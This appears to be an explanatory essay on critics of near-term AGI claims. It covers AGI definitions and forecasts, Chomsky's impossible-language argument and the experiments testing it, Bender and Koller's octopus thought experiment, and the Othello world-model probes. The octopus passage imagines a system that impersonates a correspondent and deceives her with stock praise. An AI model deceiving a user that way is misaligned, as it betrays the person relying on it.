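# Critics of near-term AGI and superintelligence claims, and their arguments

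## What is claimed, and what the critics deny

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of them. Several leading AI companies, and many researchers outside them, expect both within a few years. Their critics include linguists, computer scientists and historians. Some think the expectation is false, some think it is confused, and some think it does damage whether or not it is true.

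Nearly all of the argument concerns large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Such a model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the network predicts the next piece of text well. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions, reason through a problem before answering and use tools such as a web browser. For years they have improved these models largely by scaling, or using more data, more computing power and larger networks while keeping the basic design. One of the main disputes is how far scaling can go.

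### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Read literally, this may require good robots as well as good models, because nursing, building and cooking are economically valuable. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet that standard without a robot, but there is no agreed way to check whether it has. Stanford HAI's explainer *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* describes the same problem with the term in general, noting that people mean different things by "human-level" and that no test is universally accepted.

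Forecasters need criteria they can score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets two conditions for a commercially available system. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Because the first condition covers every such occupation, a model that beat nearly all mathematicians, programmers and lawyers would still fail if it were mediocre at project management.

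Whether AGI is near depends on the standard used. By a loose enough one, it has already arrived. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a reporter in 2024 that people twenty years earlier would have called GPT-4 generally intelligent, according to Fast Company Middle East. By the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, it has not arrived, and most of the institute's experts think it is decades away. Even small changes in wording affect the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked instead when all occupations would become fully automatable, they gave a median date 69 years later. Machines that outperformed people at every task should be able to do nearly all of any occupation,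 so the gap is a reason to treat all such dates with caution.

Money also depends on how AGI is defined. When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership in October 2025, they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asks how the panel would decide. Others predict AGI without defining it. Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes an annual *State of AI Report*, ended his October 2026 list of predictions with the two words "AGI 2027". He grades his own forecasts every year, and of the previous ten, two came true, five came partly true and three failed. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this one has no criterion to grade it by.

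### The three claims

The critics attack a more specific position than "AGI is coming". In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) calls it the "superintelligence perspective" and breaks it into three parts.

1. Within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, will sharply speed up progress.
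2. The loop will quickly produce superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Electricity took decades to change how people live, whereas on this view a century of technological progress might fit into ten years.

Each claim depends on the one before it, and each is about both the direction of AI progress and its speed. Williams, himself a sceptic, thinks the best objections apply only to speed and scale. He knows of no decisive argument against the position, and he thinks its proponents are right about the direction.

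The claim about automated research has the most official backing. OpenAI has written that it expects research done by AI systems to determine how fast the field moves within a few years. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories warned that capabilities might outpace anyone's ability to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing the pace. According to Lee, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects an AI that can take over the coding at an AI company to arrive in 2028.

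Dates for superintelligence vary more. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the military news site Defense One in November that some experts think it could arrive in 2027. Company heads have usually talked about AGI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that it "could come as early as 2026". Fortune (2025) mentioned his prediction alongside the hundreds of billions of dollars that such talk helps to justify. 2026 is almost over, and whether he was wrong depends on which of the above definitions one uses and how strong a claim one takes "could" to make.

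As of December 2026, the abilities of AI systems give the claims some support. Companies run language models as agents, which act on a computer over many steps, singly or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure of this ability is the time horizon, the length of task (timed on skilled humans) that a model completes half the time. Williams cites figures from METR, an independent evaluator, on which the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. AI systems have also found thousands of unknown security holes in widely used software and solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. They are weaker on reliability. A model fails half the tasks at its time horizon, and when METR required 80 per cent success instead, the horizon of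 Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes. They are weaker still at physical work. AAAI (2025), a report on the future of the field by an expert panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, concluded that nobody could yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, though it saw no obstacle in principle.

### What the critics deny

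Newspapers tend to line the critics up as one camp of doubters. They deny quite different things.

The critics who go furthest deny that anyone could ever build such a machine. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue that training a system on human data until it thinks like a person would take more computation than anyone could supply. If they are right, predicting an arrival date is pointless, and building larger data centres will not help.

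Yann LeCun thinks AI can reach human level, but not by the present method. In early 2025, when he was still chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the news agency AFP that the field would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", Fortune reported. He is working on a different method.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, mainly dispute the claim that AI will soon transform the economy, the change that matters to most people. They expect it to take decades, because firms and institutions absorb new technology slowly no matter how fast AI labs advance.

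Others object to the concept of AGI itself. The historian Yuval Noah Harari rejects human-level intelligence as a yardstick, though he is not a typical sceptic, since he expects AI to surpass people before long. Arseny Moskvichev, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has a more practical objection. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, he complains that AGI is so poorly defined that researchers have no roadmap and no reliable way to know when they have reached it.

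Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, denies that talk of AGI is harmless. The AAAI panel reports that many researchers who study AI's present harms suspect companies of dwelling on extreme outcomes to make their work look momentous and to distract from damage they are already doing. The panel also wonders, reasonably, whether a company profits from the story that its product will end humanity.

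These denials are logically independent, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another. Gebru's objection would stand even if AGI arrived next spring, since public money and attention could still have gone to the wrong places in the meantime. An AI proof of a famous theorem is evidence against the claim that language models could never produce one, but it has little bearing on how fast hospitals change their procedures. Someone can also doubt the current method and still worry about the danger. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the best-known researchers on catastrophic AI risk, sat on the AAAI panel and thinks the vast investment in scaling is misplaced, according to TechSpot.

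People who doubt the present method usually infer that AGI is far off, because a new method takes time to find. That inference is sound as long as humans have to find it. But if scaled-up language models become good enough at research to discover their own replacement, the companies could be right about the timing even if LeCun is right about the method. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the claim about automated research.

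### What researchers say when asked

In the AAAI report of March 2025, 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. This figure is the most quoted evidence that the field sides with the critics. Fortune took it to mean that most academics in the field appeared to back LeCun.

The 76 per cent figure comes from AAAI's survey of its own community, which had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent a corporate research laboratory; 53 per cent were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 per cent took the questions on reasoning and only 31 per cent those on robots and other embodied AI, where, according to the report, self-selection may bias the results. The 76 per cent is therefore probably a share of those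 who chose the AGI questions, though TechSpot and others presented it as a share of all 475.

The wording of the question matters more. "Current AI approaches" is broader than language models, so these respondents doubted more than LeCun did. But they were judging whether scaling would be enough, not when AGI would arrive. A respondent who expected one more breakthrough in 2027 and AGI in 2028 could consistently answer "very unlikely", as could one who thought the whole project hopeless. The respondents also answered by early 2025, before most of the results that now make the claims look plausible. It is now hard to say what "current approaches" covers, because developers have added a great deal of training in reasoning and tool use to the original method.

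Nobody seems to have asked the same question since. The closest survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's from April and May 2026, which asked about dates and used the strict definition given above. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the institute's panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039. Multiplying these by the 80 per cent gives, very roughly, a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039. The median expert expects AGI much later than the companies do, but still considers it likely this century.

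Other forecasters give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to its 2025 survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. That is a stricter standard of capability than the institute's 90 per cent of tasks, yet the date is twenty years earlier, so definitions cannot explain the whole disagreement. The results also depend on who answers. People who seek out a forecasting exercise run by the group behind *AI 2027* are presumably not a random sample, and the review of forecasting methods warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent optimists about the field.

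Forecasters who expected faster progress have been more accurate about AI test scores. Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that the longest 80 per cent time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, but Mythos had nearly reached that before the survey closed in May. It is much less clear whether people who underestimate test scores also underestimate how soon machines will be able to do every office job, because forecasts about that can't yet be checked. In a November 2026 article, Sandle described another poll, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. They may fear superintelligence, or they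 may object to the harm AI is already causing.

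## Chomsky's case against language models

Noam Chomsky has been the leading figure in theoretical linguistics since the late 1950s. In March 2023, just over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he attacked it in the New York Times with Ian Roberts, also a linguist, and Jeffrey Watumull, an AI director at a technology company. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) accept that machines may one day match people ("That day may come, but its dawn is not yet breaking"), but they rule out getting there with programs like ChatGPT. They grant these programs a few narrow uses, such as helping with computer programming and suggesting rhymes for light verse.

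### What the essay argues

The three authors begin by contrasting how humans and ChatGPT learn. A human mind works from small amounts of information and looks for explanations, while ChatGPT takes in hundreds of terabytes of data, finds correlations and extrapolates the most probable response.

Chomsky and colleagues use a falling apple to distinguish description and prediction from explanation. Reporting that a dropped apple falls is a description. "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds a cause, such as gravity, and so implies a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened otherwise. Without gravity, the apple would not have fallen. Chomsky and colleagues accept that descriptions and predictions are valuable and can be correct, but they think machine learning goes no further because it posits no causal mechanisms or physical laws.

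An explanation also rules things out, and Chomsky and his coauthors call the failure to do so the deepest flaw of these programs. A program that can learn anything can learn that the earth is flat as well as that it is round. Their main evidence is that models learn, with "equal facility," both real languages and languages that no human could acquire.

They also offer the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which English speakers take to mean that there is no point in talking to John. A program working by analogy might misread it. Dropping the last two words of "John ate an apple" leaves "John ate", which still means that he ate something or other. By the same pattern, dropping "Bill" from "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" should leave a sentence meaning that John will not talk to someone or other, but it doesn't. They conclude that nobody could learn the rules of English just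 by taking in data.

The last charge is moral indifference. Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable for people. It summarised both sides and, when pressed, replied that it had no moral beliefs and that responsibility lay with the humans who design and use it. The authors liken this to a "just following orders" defence. They also cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced racist and misogynistic messages in 2016 after users fed it offensive material. They argue that a program that cannot reason from moral principles will either say anything or, once its makers restrain it, say nothing of interest.

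### Innate grammar and impossible languages

The essay draws on Chomsky's theory that children are born with mental machinery specific to language, which he calls universal grammar. The main argument for it, called the poverty of the stimulus, is that the sentences a child hears are too few, and fit too many possible grammars, to single out the grammar the child ends up with. Part of that grammar must therefore be innate.

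Linguists usually illustrate this with English questions. Tim Hunter of UCLA sets out the example in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024), a reply to an experiment discussed below. "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?" A learner who had heard only short pairs like this could conclude that the rule is to move the third word to the front. Applied to "The dog in the corner will bark", that rule gives "In the dog the corner will bark?" Moving the first "will" fails too, because "The dog that will chase the cat will bark" would become "Will the dog that chase the cat will bark?" Moving the last "will" fails on other sentences. The correct rule depends on structure. It moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, however many words come before it. On Chomsky's account, children settle on this rule without having heard enough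 sentences to exclude the others.

If people are born equipped for rules of that kind, there should be some languages they can't acquire. These are called impossible languages, and the standard example is a language with a rule that depends on counting words. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) constructed a negation rule that puts "not" at the beginning of a sentence with an even number of words and at the end of one with an odd number. "The horse has enjoyed the school" has six words, so its negation is "Not the horse has enjoyed the school". "The girl is given cats" has five, so it becomes "The girl is given cats not". Adding "old" before "horse" in the first sentence would move "not" to the end. A programmer could write this rule in a line or two of code, but no known human language has one like it.

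The evidence that people cannot learn such rules is limited. Raising children on an impossible language would be deeply unethical, as Kallini and Potts (2025) note in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, so researchers have mostly taught small artificial grammars. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, describe an experiment in which people learned two sets of rules in a foreign language, one based on structure and one on word order, and then went into a brain scanner. Broca's area, a region important for speech, became less and less active as they worked with the unnatural word-order rules. But Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, point out that the participants learned the impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one.

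Hunter's answer to this kind of result is that an adult can solve a simple artificial grammar as a puzzle, using other mental faculties. This is plausible, but it also makes the theory harder to test, since a person's success at learning an impossible rule no longer counts against it.

### Three theses in one essay

The essay makes three claims without distinguishing them. The first is that models cannot do certain things, such as interpret a tricky sentence or explain why an apple falls. The second is that models provide no insight into how humans learn and use language. The third is that models have no minds, so nothing they produce is thought or moral judgment.

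Companies and forecasters define AGI by the work a system can perform. Under those definitions, only the thesis about what models can do bears on when AGI arrives. A machine could do every office job without having a mind or being any use as a theory of how toddlers learn to talk. Chomsky and colleagues use a more demanding definition, under which AGI would surpass people in insight, creativity and every other distinctively human faculty. If insight requires a mind, whether models have minds matters as well. But in that case no amount of performance could show that AGI had arrived, and the companies are making a different claim.

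Chomsky's point about impossible languages is a good objection to treating a language model as a theory of human language. He once explained it in an email to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) quote in *Anything Goes?*. In his analogy, a physicist offers a theory that consists of two words, "Anything goes". The theory accommodates every known law of nature and every impossible one too, so it explains nothing. The point makes little sense as an objection to the model's abilities, because a learner that can master more languages than we can is, if anything, more capable.

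### The experiments

When the essay came out, its claim about impossible languages rested on one experiment. The essay's online version linked to that experiment, as the experimenters note in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025). In 2020, they trained four copies of a network, one on ordinary English and three on altered versions. For one altered version, they cut each sentence at a random point and reversed the second part. According to Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?*, the networks trained on altered English did nearly as well on a grammar test as the one trained on real English.

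Those were recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. ChatGPT and its rivals are transformers, which can directly use any earlier word in their input. So the essay's claim about "ChatGPT and similar programs" relied on results from a different kind of network.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, repeated the test on a transformer. They trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 design, from scratch on about 100 million words of English chosen to resemble what a child might hear. They then did the same with about a dozen altered versions of that text, training five copies of the model on each. Some versions shuffled the words of every sentence, either at random or by a fixed scheme. Others reversed all or part of the sentence. The subtlest moved the marker that shows whether a verb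 is singular or plural. The marker came straight after the verb in the control language ("He clean S his very messy bookshelf") and four words later in the counting language ("He clean his very messy bookshelf S").

Their main measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next word or word fragment. Lower is better. Random shuffling gave the highest perplexity, followed by shuffles that used a fixed order for each sentence length. Swapping words within small groups raised it less. Reversed English was close to its control, and the counting language was even closer to its own. Because an average over all words can hide how well a model has learned a rule about one marker, Kallini and colleagues also tested the marker by itself. The models learned both rules, but they predicted the marker better when it followed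 the verb than when it came four words later.

They attribute GPT-2's unequal success in learning possible and impossible languages to information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together. Predicting text from left to right favours languages with this property, and human listeners may favour them for a similar reason.

### Objections from Chomsky's side

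Hunter thinks the counting experiment was wrong to compare the counting language with one that puts the marker next to its verb. Linguists claim that people easily learn rules linking words that are far apart, provided the rules follow sentence structure, but do not learn rules that count. A fair test would compare the counting language with one where the marker also sits away from the verb but at a structural boundary, such as the end of the object, as in "He clean the bookshelf S with glee". Quanta Magazine reports that Hunter suspects networks would learn this more natural language less easily than the counting one. Christopher Potts, one of the original experimenters, told the magazine that his team planned to take up the comparison.

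Bowers and Mitchell object to the choice of languages. They say that randomly shuffled text has no word order to learn, and that a shuffle that differs for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once, which any learner would find harder than one. The models learned most of the other altered languages almost as easily as English, so Bowers and Mitchell conclude that models lack human biases. Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the GPT-2 experiment, reply that every altered version was harder to learn than English.

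Both descriptions fit the results. The gaps are real, which refutes the essay's claim about equal facility. But many of them are small, and a small gap is weak evidence that transformers share our particular biases.

Experiments in other languages have not settled the matter. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on matched translations in twelve languages and on scrambled versions of each. In eleven languages, the real version had lower average perplexity than all the scrambled ones throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping each pair of neighbouring words made no significant difference. Comparisons between languages were less clear, since Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder for the model than English scrambled in groups of three words.

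They also reordered only the words within noun phrases, producing sentences such as "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot". No known language uses that order, yet the altered text had lower perplexity than the original. This is probably because the researchers had imposed one strict order where real languages allow exceptions, and a strict order is easier to predict. Perplexity therefore partly measures how regular a text is, which differs from how closely it resembles a human language.

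Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a negative result with nine languages. Of 54 comparisons between a real language and an altered one, 28 favoured the real language, about what chance would give. They had split text into words differently from earlier experimenters and changed some training settings, and they concede that such choices could have affected the result. They add that a genuine bias shouldn't be so fragile. I agree that this counts against the positive results if a change of settings can erase them, but the same fragility makes the negative result hard to rely on. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, think strong claims on either side are premature because there is no agreed measure of how impossible a language is.

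### Network design and size

Whether a network learns impossible languages less well than English seems to depend on its design. Wang and Ma compared GPT-2 with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. On 10,000 simple sentences, GPT-2's final prediction error was about twice as high for the negation language as for English, and higher still for reversed English. The LSTMs showed little difference between the three, which matches the 2020 result on recurrent networks. On a larger body of text, though, GPT-2 learned the negation language about as well as English. Wang and Ma trained only one network per condition, so these results need to be replicated.

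Size and prior training may matter more. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with up to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The percentages below show how much higher perplexity was on the altered language than on its control.

| Altered language | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 1.2% |
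| Sentence partly reversed | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues see this as support for Chomsky's original claim. But the newer models had already trained on trillions of words or word fragments before they were given any altered sentences. They were learning to disguise a language they had already learned, which is closer to an adult picking up pig Latin than to a child learning to speak. Model size alone doesn't explain the gaps either. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, had a gap of 2.2 per cent on the counting language, while a Llama model six times larger had a gap of 13.2 per cent. The Qwen models had trained on about twice as much text.

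So the essay's claim was wrong about small transformers trained from scratch and is closer to the truth for large pretrained ones. That may weaken the case for using large models as theories of the human mind, but it is no reason to expect them to stop improving.

### Does their success refute innate grammar?

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi replied in 2023 with *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. As Yang and colleagues summarise his position, the models can themselves serve as comprehensive theories of language, and so challenge the rule-based theories that Chomsky's followers build. The models learned to produce grammatical English without anyone writing a universal grammar into them. If the case for innate grammar is that syntax cannot be learned without it, they are a counterexample.

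The obvious reply is that the models needed far more text than a child does. The Qwen models trained on 18 trillion words and word fragments, over a hundred thousand times the 100 million words in the child-sized collection that the GPT-2 experiments used. A network's success in learning grammar from that much text does not show that a child could learn it from 100 million words. Bowers and Mitchell take this need for data as a sign that models lack the innate biases that let children learn quickly.

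Small models are therefore the better test of Piantadosi's argument. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tested transformers trained on as little as 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. Each test item paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a model was right if the grammatical sentence had lower perplexity. Even the models trained on the least data did better than chance, though that is a weak standard for a skill nearly every child masters, and some constructions remained harder than others. The result still suggests that ordinary text contains more indirect evidence about sentence structure than the poverty argument implies.

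Chomsky's allies have a more basic objection. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics", arguing that the models are probabilistic and work on strings of words, whereas human language comes from an internal system that builds hierarchical thoughts. Futrell and Mahowald answer that children receive language as a stream of sound, yet nobody infers that children can represent only sound. They cite experiments in which networks trained to turn statements into questions first learned a rule based on word order, but learned the structural rule when given the same data and a different training objective.

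They think linguistic theory still describes human grammar better than any model does, and that people may well have innate biases, including some specific to language. But they reject the idea that those biases must be strict and purely linguistic. This seems right to me as far as the evidence goes. The models have undermined the claim that no general learner could acquire syntax, but they don't show how children acquire it.

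In this literature, the defence of Chomsky's position now comes mostly from others. Both sides are still arguing over what he said in 2023, in the essay and in a podcast interview. Kallini and colleagues report that he said in the interview that the models' inability to tell possible from impossible languages "can't be modified".

### How models handle the essay's examples

The thesis about performance, which is the one that matters for AGI, has held up worst. In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that he had typed the sentence about stubborn John into ChatGPT, within days of the publication of Chomsky's essay. ChatGPT seemed to interpret the sentence correctly from context, and Aaronson thought it bizarre that Chomsky had not checked. Aaronson was on leave to work at OpenAI at the time, though he says nobody there asked him to reply.

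Linguists have since tested models on harder sentences. One group of critics asked models to suppose that "glart" means both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing, and then to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, professional linguists who admit they were unsure of the answer themselves, asked newer models the same question in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and added that the answer might change if "glart" worked like the Spanish "me gusta", where the thing that pleases is the subject. This is one anecdote, and Futrell and Mahowald do not recommend judging models by single prompts.

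Current chatbots can also explain why the apple falls and what would happen without gravity. This is weak evidence, because the explanation is in many textbooks and the essay has been online since 2023. Mathematics is a better test of whether a machine can establish what could not be the case, because a proof does that. When AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, they showed that no counterexample can exist, and they had no published proof to copy.

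A defender of the essay could say, correctly, that a proof is not a causal explanation. They could also say that today's systems, with their extra training in reasoning, are no longer programs like the ChatGPT of 2023. The second defence may preserve the essay's claim about pattern matching, but it makes the essay irrelevant to the systems that companies now expect to become AGI.

The conversation about Mars was weak evidence. Aaronson points out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid taking sides because it was a consumer product, and that critics would have complained more loudly if its answers had been preachy. Its evasions therefore reflected company policy. Firm opinions would have reflected company policy too if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to give them, so Chomsky and colleagues could fairly say that neither version shows moral judgment.

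The remaining thesis is about minds. One reader told Aaronson that he had missed the point by describing ChatGPT's output, when the essay was about its capabilities. The reader wrote that ChatGPT only seems to interpret sentences. Aaronson replied that in that case it also only seems to write working code, and will only seem to change civilisation. This is a strong answer about AGI, since code that passes every test is as useful as code that somebody understood. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT understands anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a thought experiment about an octopus to address whether a system trained only on text ever could.

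## Bender and Koller's octopus and the question of meaning

Computational linguists Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University devised the octopus thought experiment as a warning to their own field. By 2020, researchers were routinely writing that language models "understood" text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), replied that a system trained only to predict text "cannot in principle" learn what the text means. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a guide to the debate, traces it to a long Twitter argument in 2018.

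### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is extremely clever and very good at spotting statistical patterns, but it has never seen the islands or anything on them. After listening long enough, it can predict B's replies very accurately. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

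Small talk goes well because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus cannot help, and A would discover the deception if the bear did not reach her first.

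The argument behind the story has three premises.

1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language. Bender and Koller choose the speaker's communicative intent, or what the speaker is trying to get across, and they define understanding as recovering that intent from the words.
2. A language model's training data contains only form, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file.
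3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to reconstruct the relation.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They also predict that such a system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" however much text it was trained on. People keep saying new things about a changing world, so an octopus that had not learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies.

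Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Bender and Koller support it with another thought experiment, in which a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees what any program does when it runs. They say it would be ridiculous to ask the model for a program's output, because nothing in the training data shows how to execute code.

Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that state what output some code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its designer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This may concede more than they intended, because ordinary prose is full of similar material. Recipes, repair manuals and accident reports all describe what somebody did and what happened next.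 Experiments can test whether a learner needs special equipment to use such clues.

### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

The octopus thought experiment has two well-known precursors. In one, from 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who speaks no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. Searle held that nothing in the room understands Chinese, even though the answers look to people outside as if they came from someone who does.

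Searle assumes that the room performs perfectly, so his argument sets no limit on what a machine can do. Even if he is right, a machine could outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is how OpenAI's charter defines AGI, without understanding any of it. Bender and Koller, by contrast, expect performance to break down. In the teaching notes *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) also interprets them as arguing that complicated enough questions would necessarily expose the octopus.

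Ten years after Searle, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more unknown characters. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, where grounding is the link between a symbol and the thing it stands for. He was more hopeful than Searle. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that he was criticizing the older kind of AI, which followed hand-written rules for manipulating symbols, and that he thought combining symbols with neural networks could solve the problem.

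Harnad does not think language models have solved the symbol grounding problem. In a blog post, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), he writes that they pass text-only tests by "cheating with a superhuman database of texts produced by grounded human heads". He thinks a machine could ground its words only if it could sense and handle things. But because he accepts that the models pass, he now concedes much of what Searle conceded about performance.

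### "Stochastic parrots"

This phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. "Stochastic" means involving chance. They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". This claim about meaning repeats the conclusion of the octopus paper.

According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, Bender told the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2026 that much of the 2021 paper was about other things, including environmental harm, bias and poor data collection. She added that the phrase referred to language models, not all AI, and that she had not meant it as an insult.

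Other people have used "stochastic parrot" more loosely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Tyson reports in *LLM?* that Bender thinks the tweet missed the point. An essay attacking the argument, *polly wants a better argument*, objects that people use the phrase to dismiss every language model, including those that meet Bender and Koller's own criteria for grounding, and *on flocks* avoids the phrase because it attracts too many quarrels. Experimenters have treated it as a hypothesis to refute, as the title of *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) shows.

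Bender has sometimes made a stronger claim. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it questions to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, this is false. A toy that answers at random could not regularly write software that passes its tests. One can defend the weaker claim that a system trained only to produce likely text has not been trained to tell the truth.

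### Testing the prediction

In a footnote, Bender and Koller described asking GPT-2 for help with a bear and some sticks. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, but that doesn't necessarily refute the argument. The web contains a lot of advice about bears, and a chatbot could in principle be recycling it, as the octopus recycled B's compliments.

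Success at a new task is better evidence, because an agent repairing unfamiliar software, for example, cannot rely on stored replies. But such agents have usually also learned from feedback and from the results of their own actions, and Bender and Koller's strict claim covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Researchers have therefore tested that claim on small networks whose training they control completely.

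### The Othello experiments

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) cites Bender and Koller among those who think prediction is inherently limiting. It examines whether a network trained to predict sequences learns only surface statistics or also builds a world model, an internal representation of the process that produces the sequences.

Li and colleagues used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was only a list of the squares played, with each square represented by an arbitrary token, so the network started with no information about the rules, the colours or even which squares were neighbours.

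After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy still made almost no illegal predictions in games it could not have seen.

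Next they trained a probe, a second and much smaller network, to work out from the first network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. Probes of an untrained network got roughly a quarter wrong.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed, then let the network finish its calculation. Its predictions of legal moves then fitted the altered board, with 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for the predictions it made without the intervention. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, which were unlike anything in the training data.

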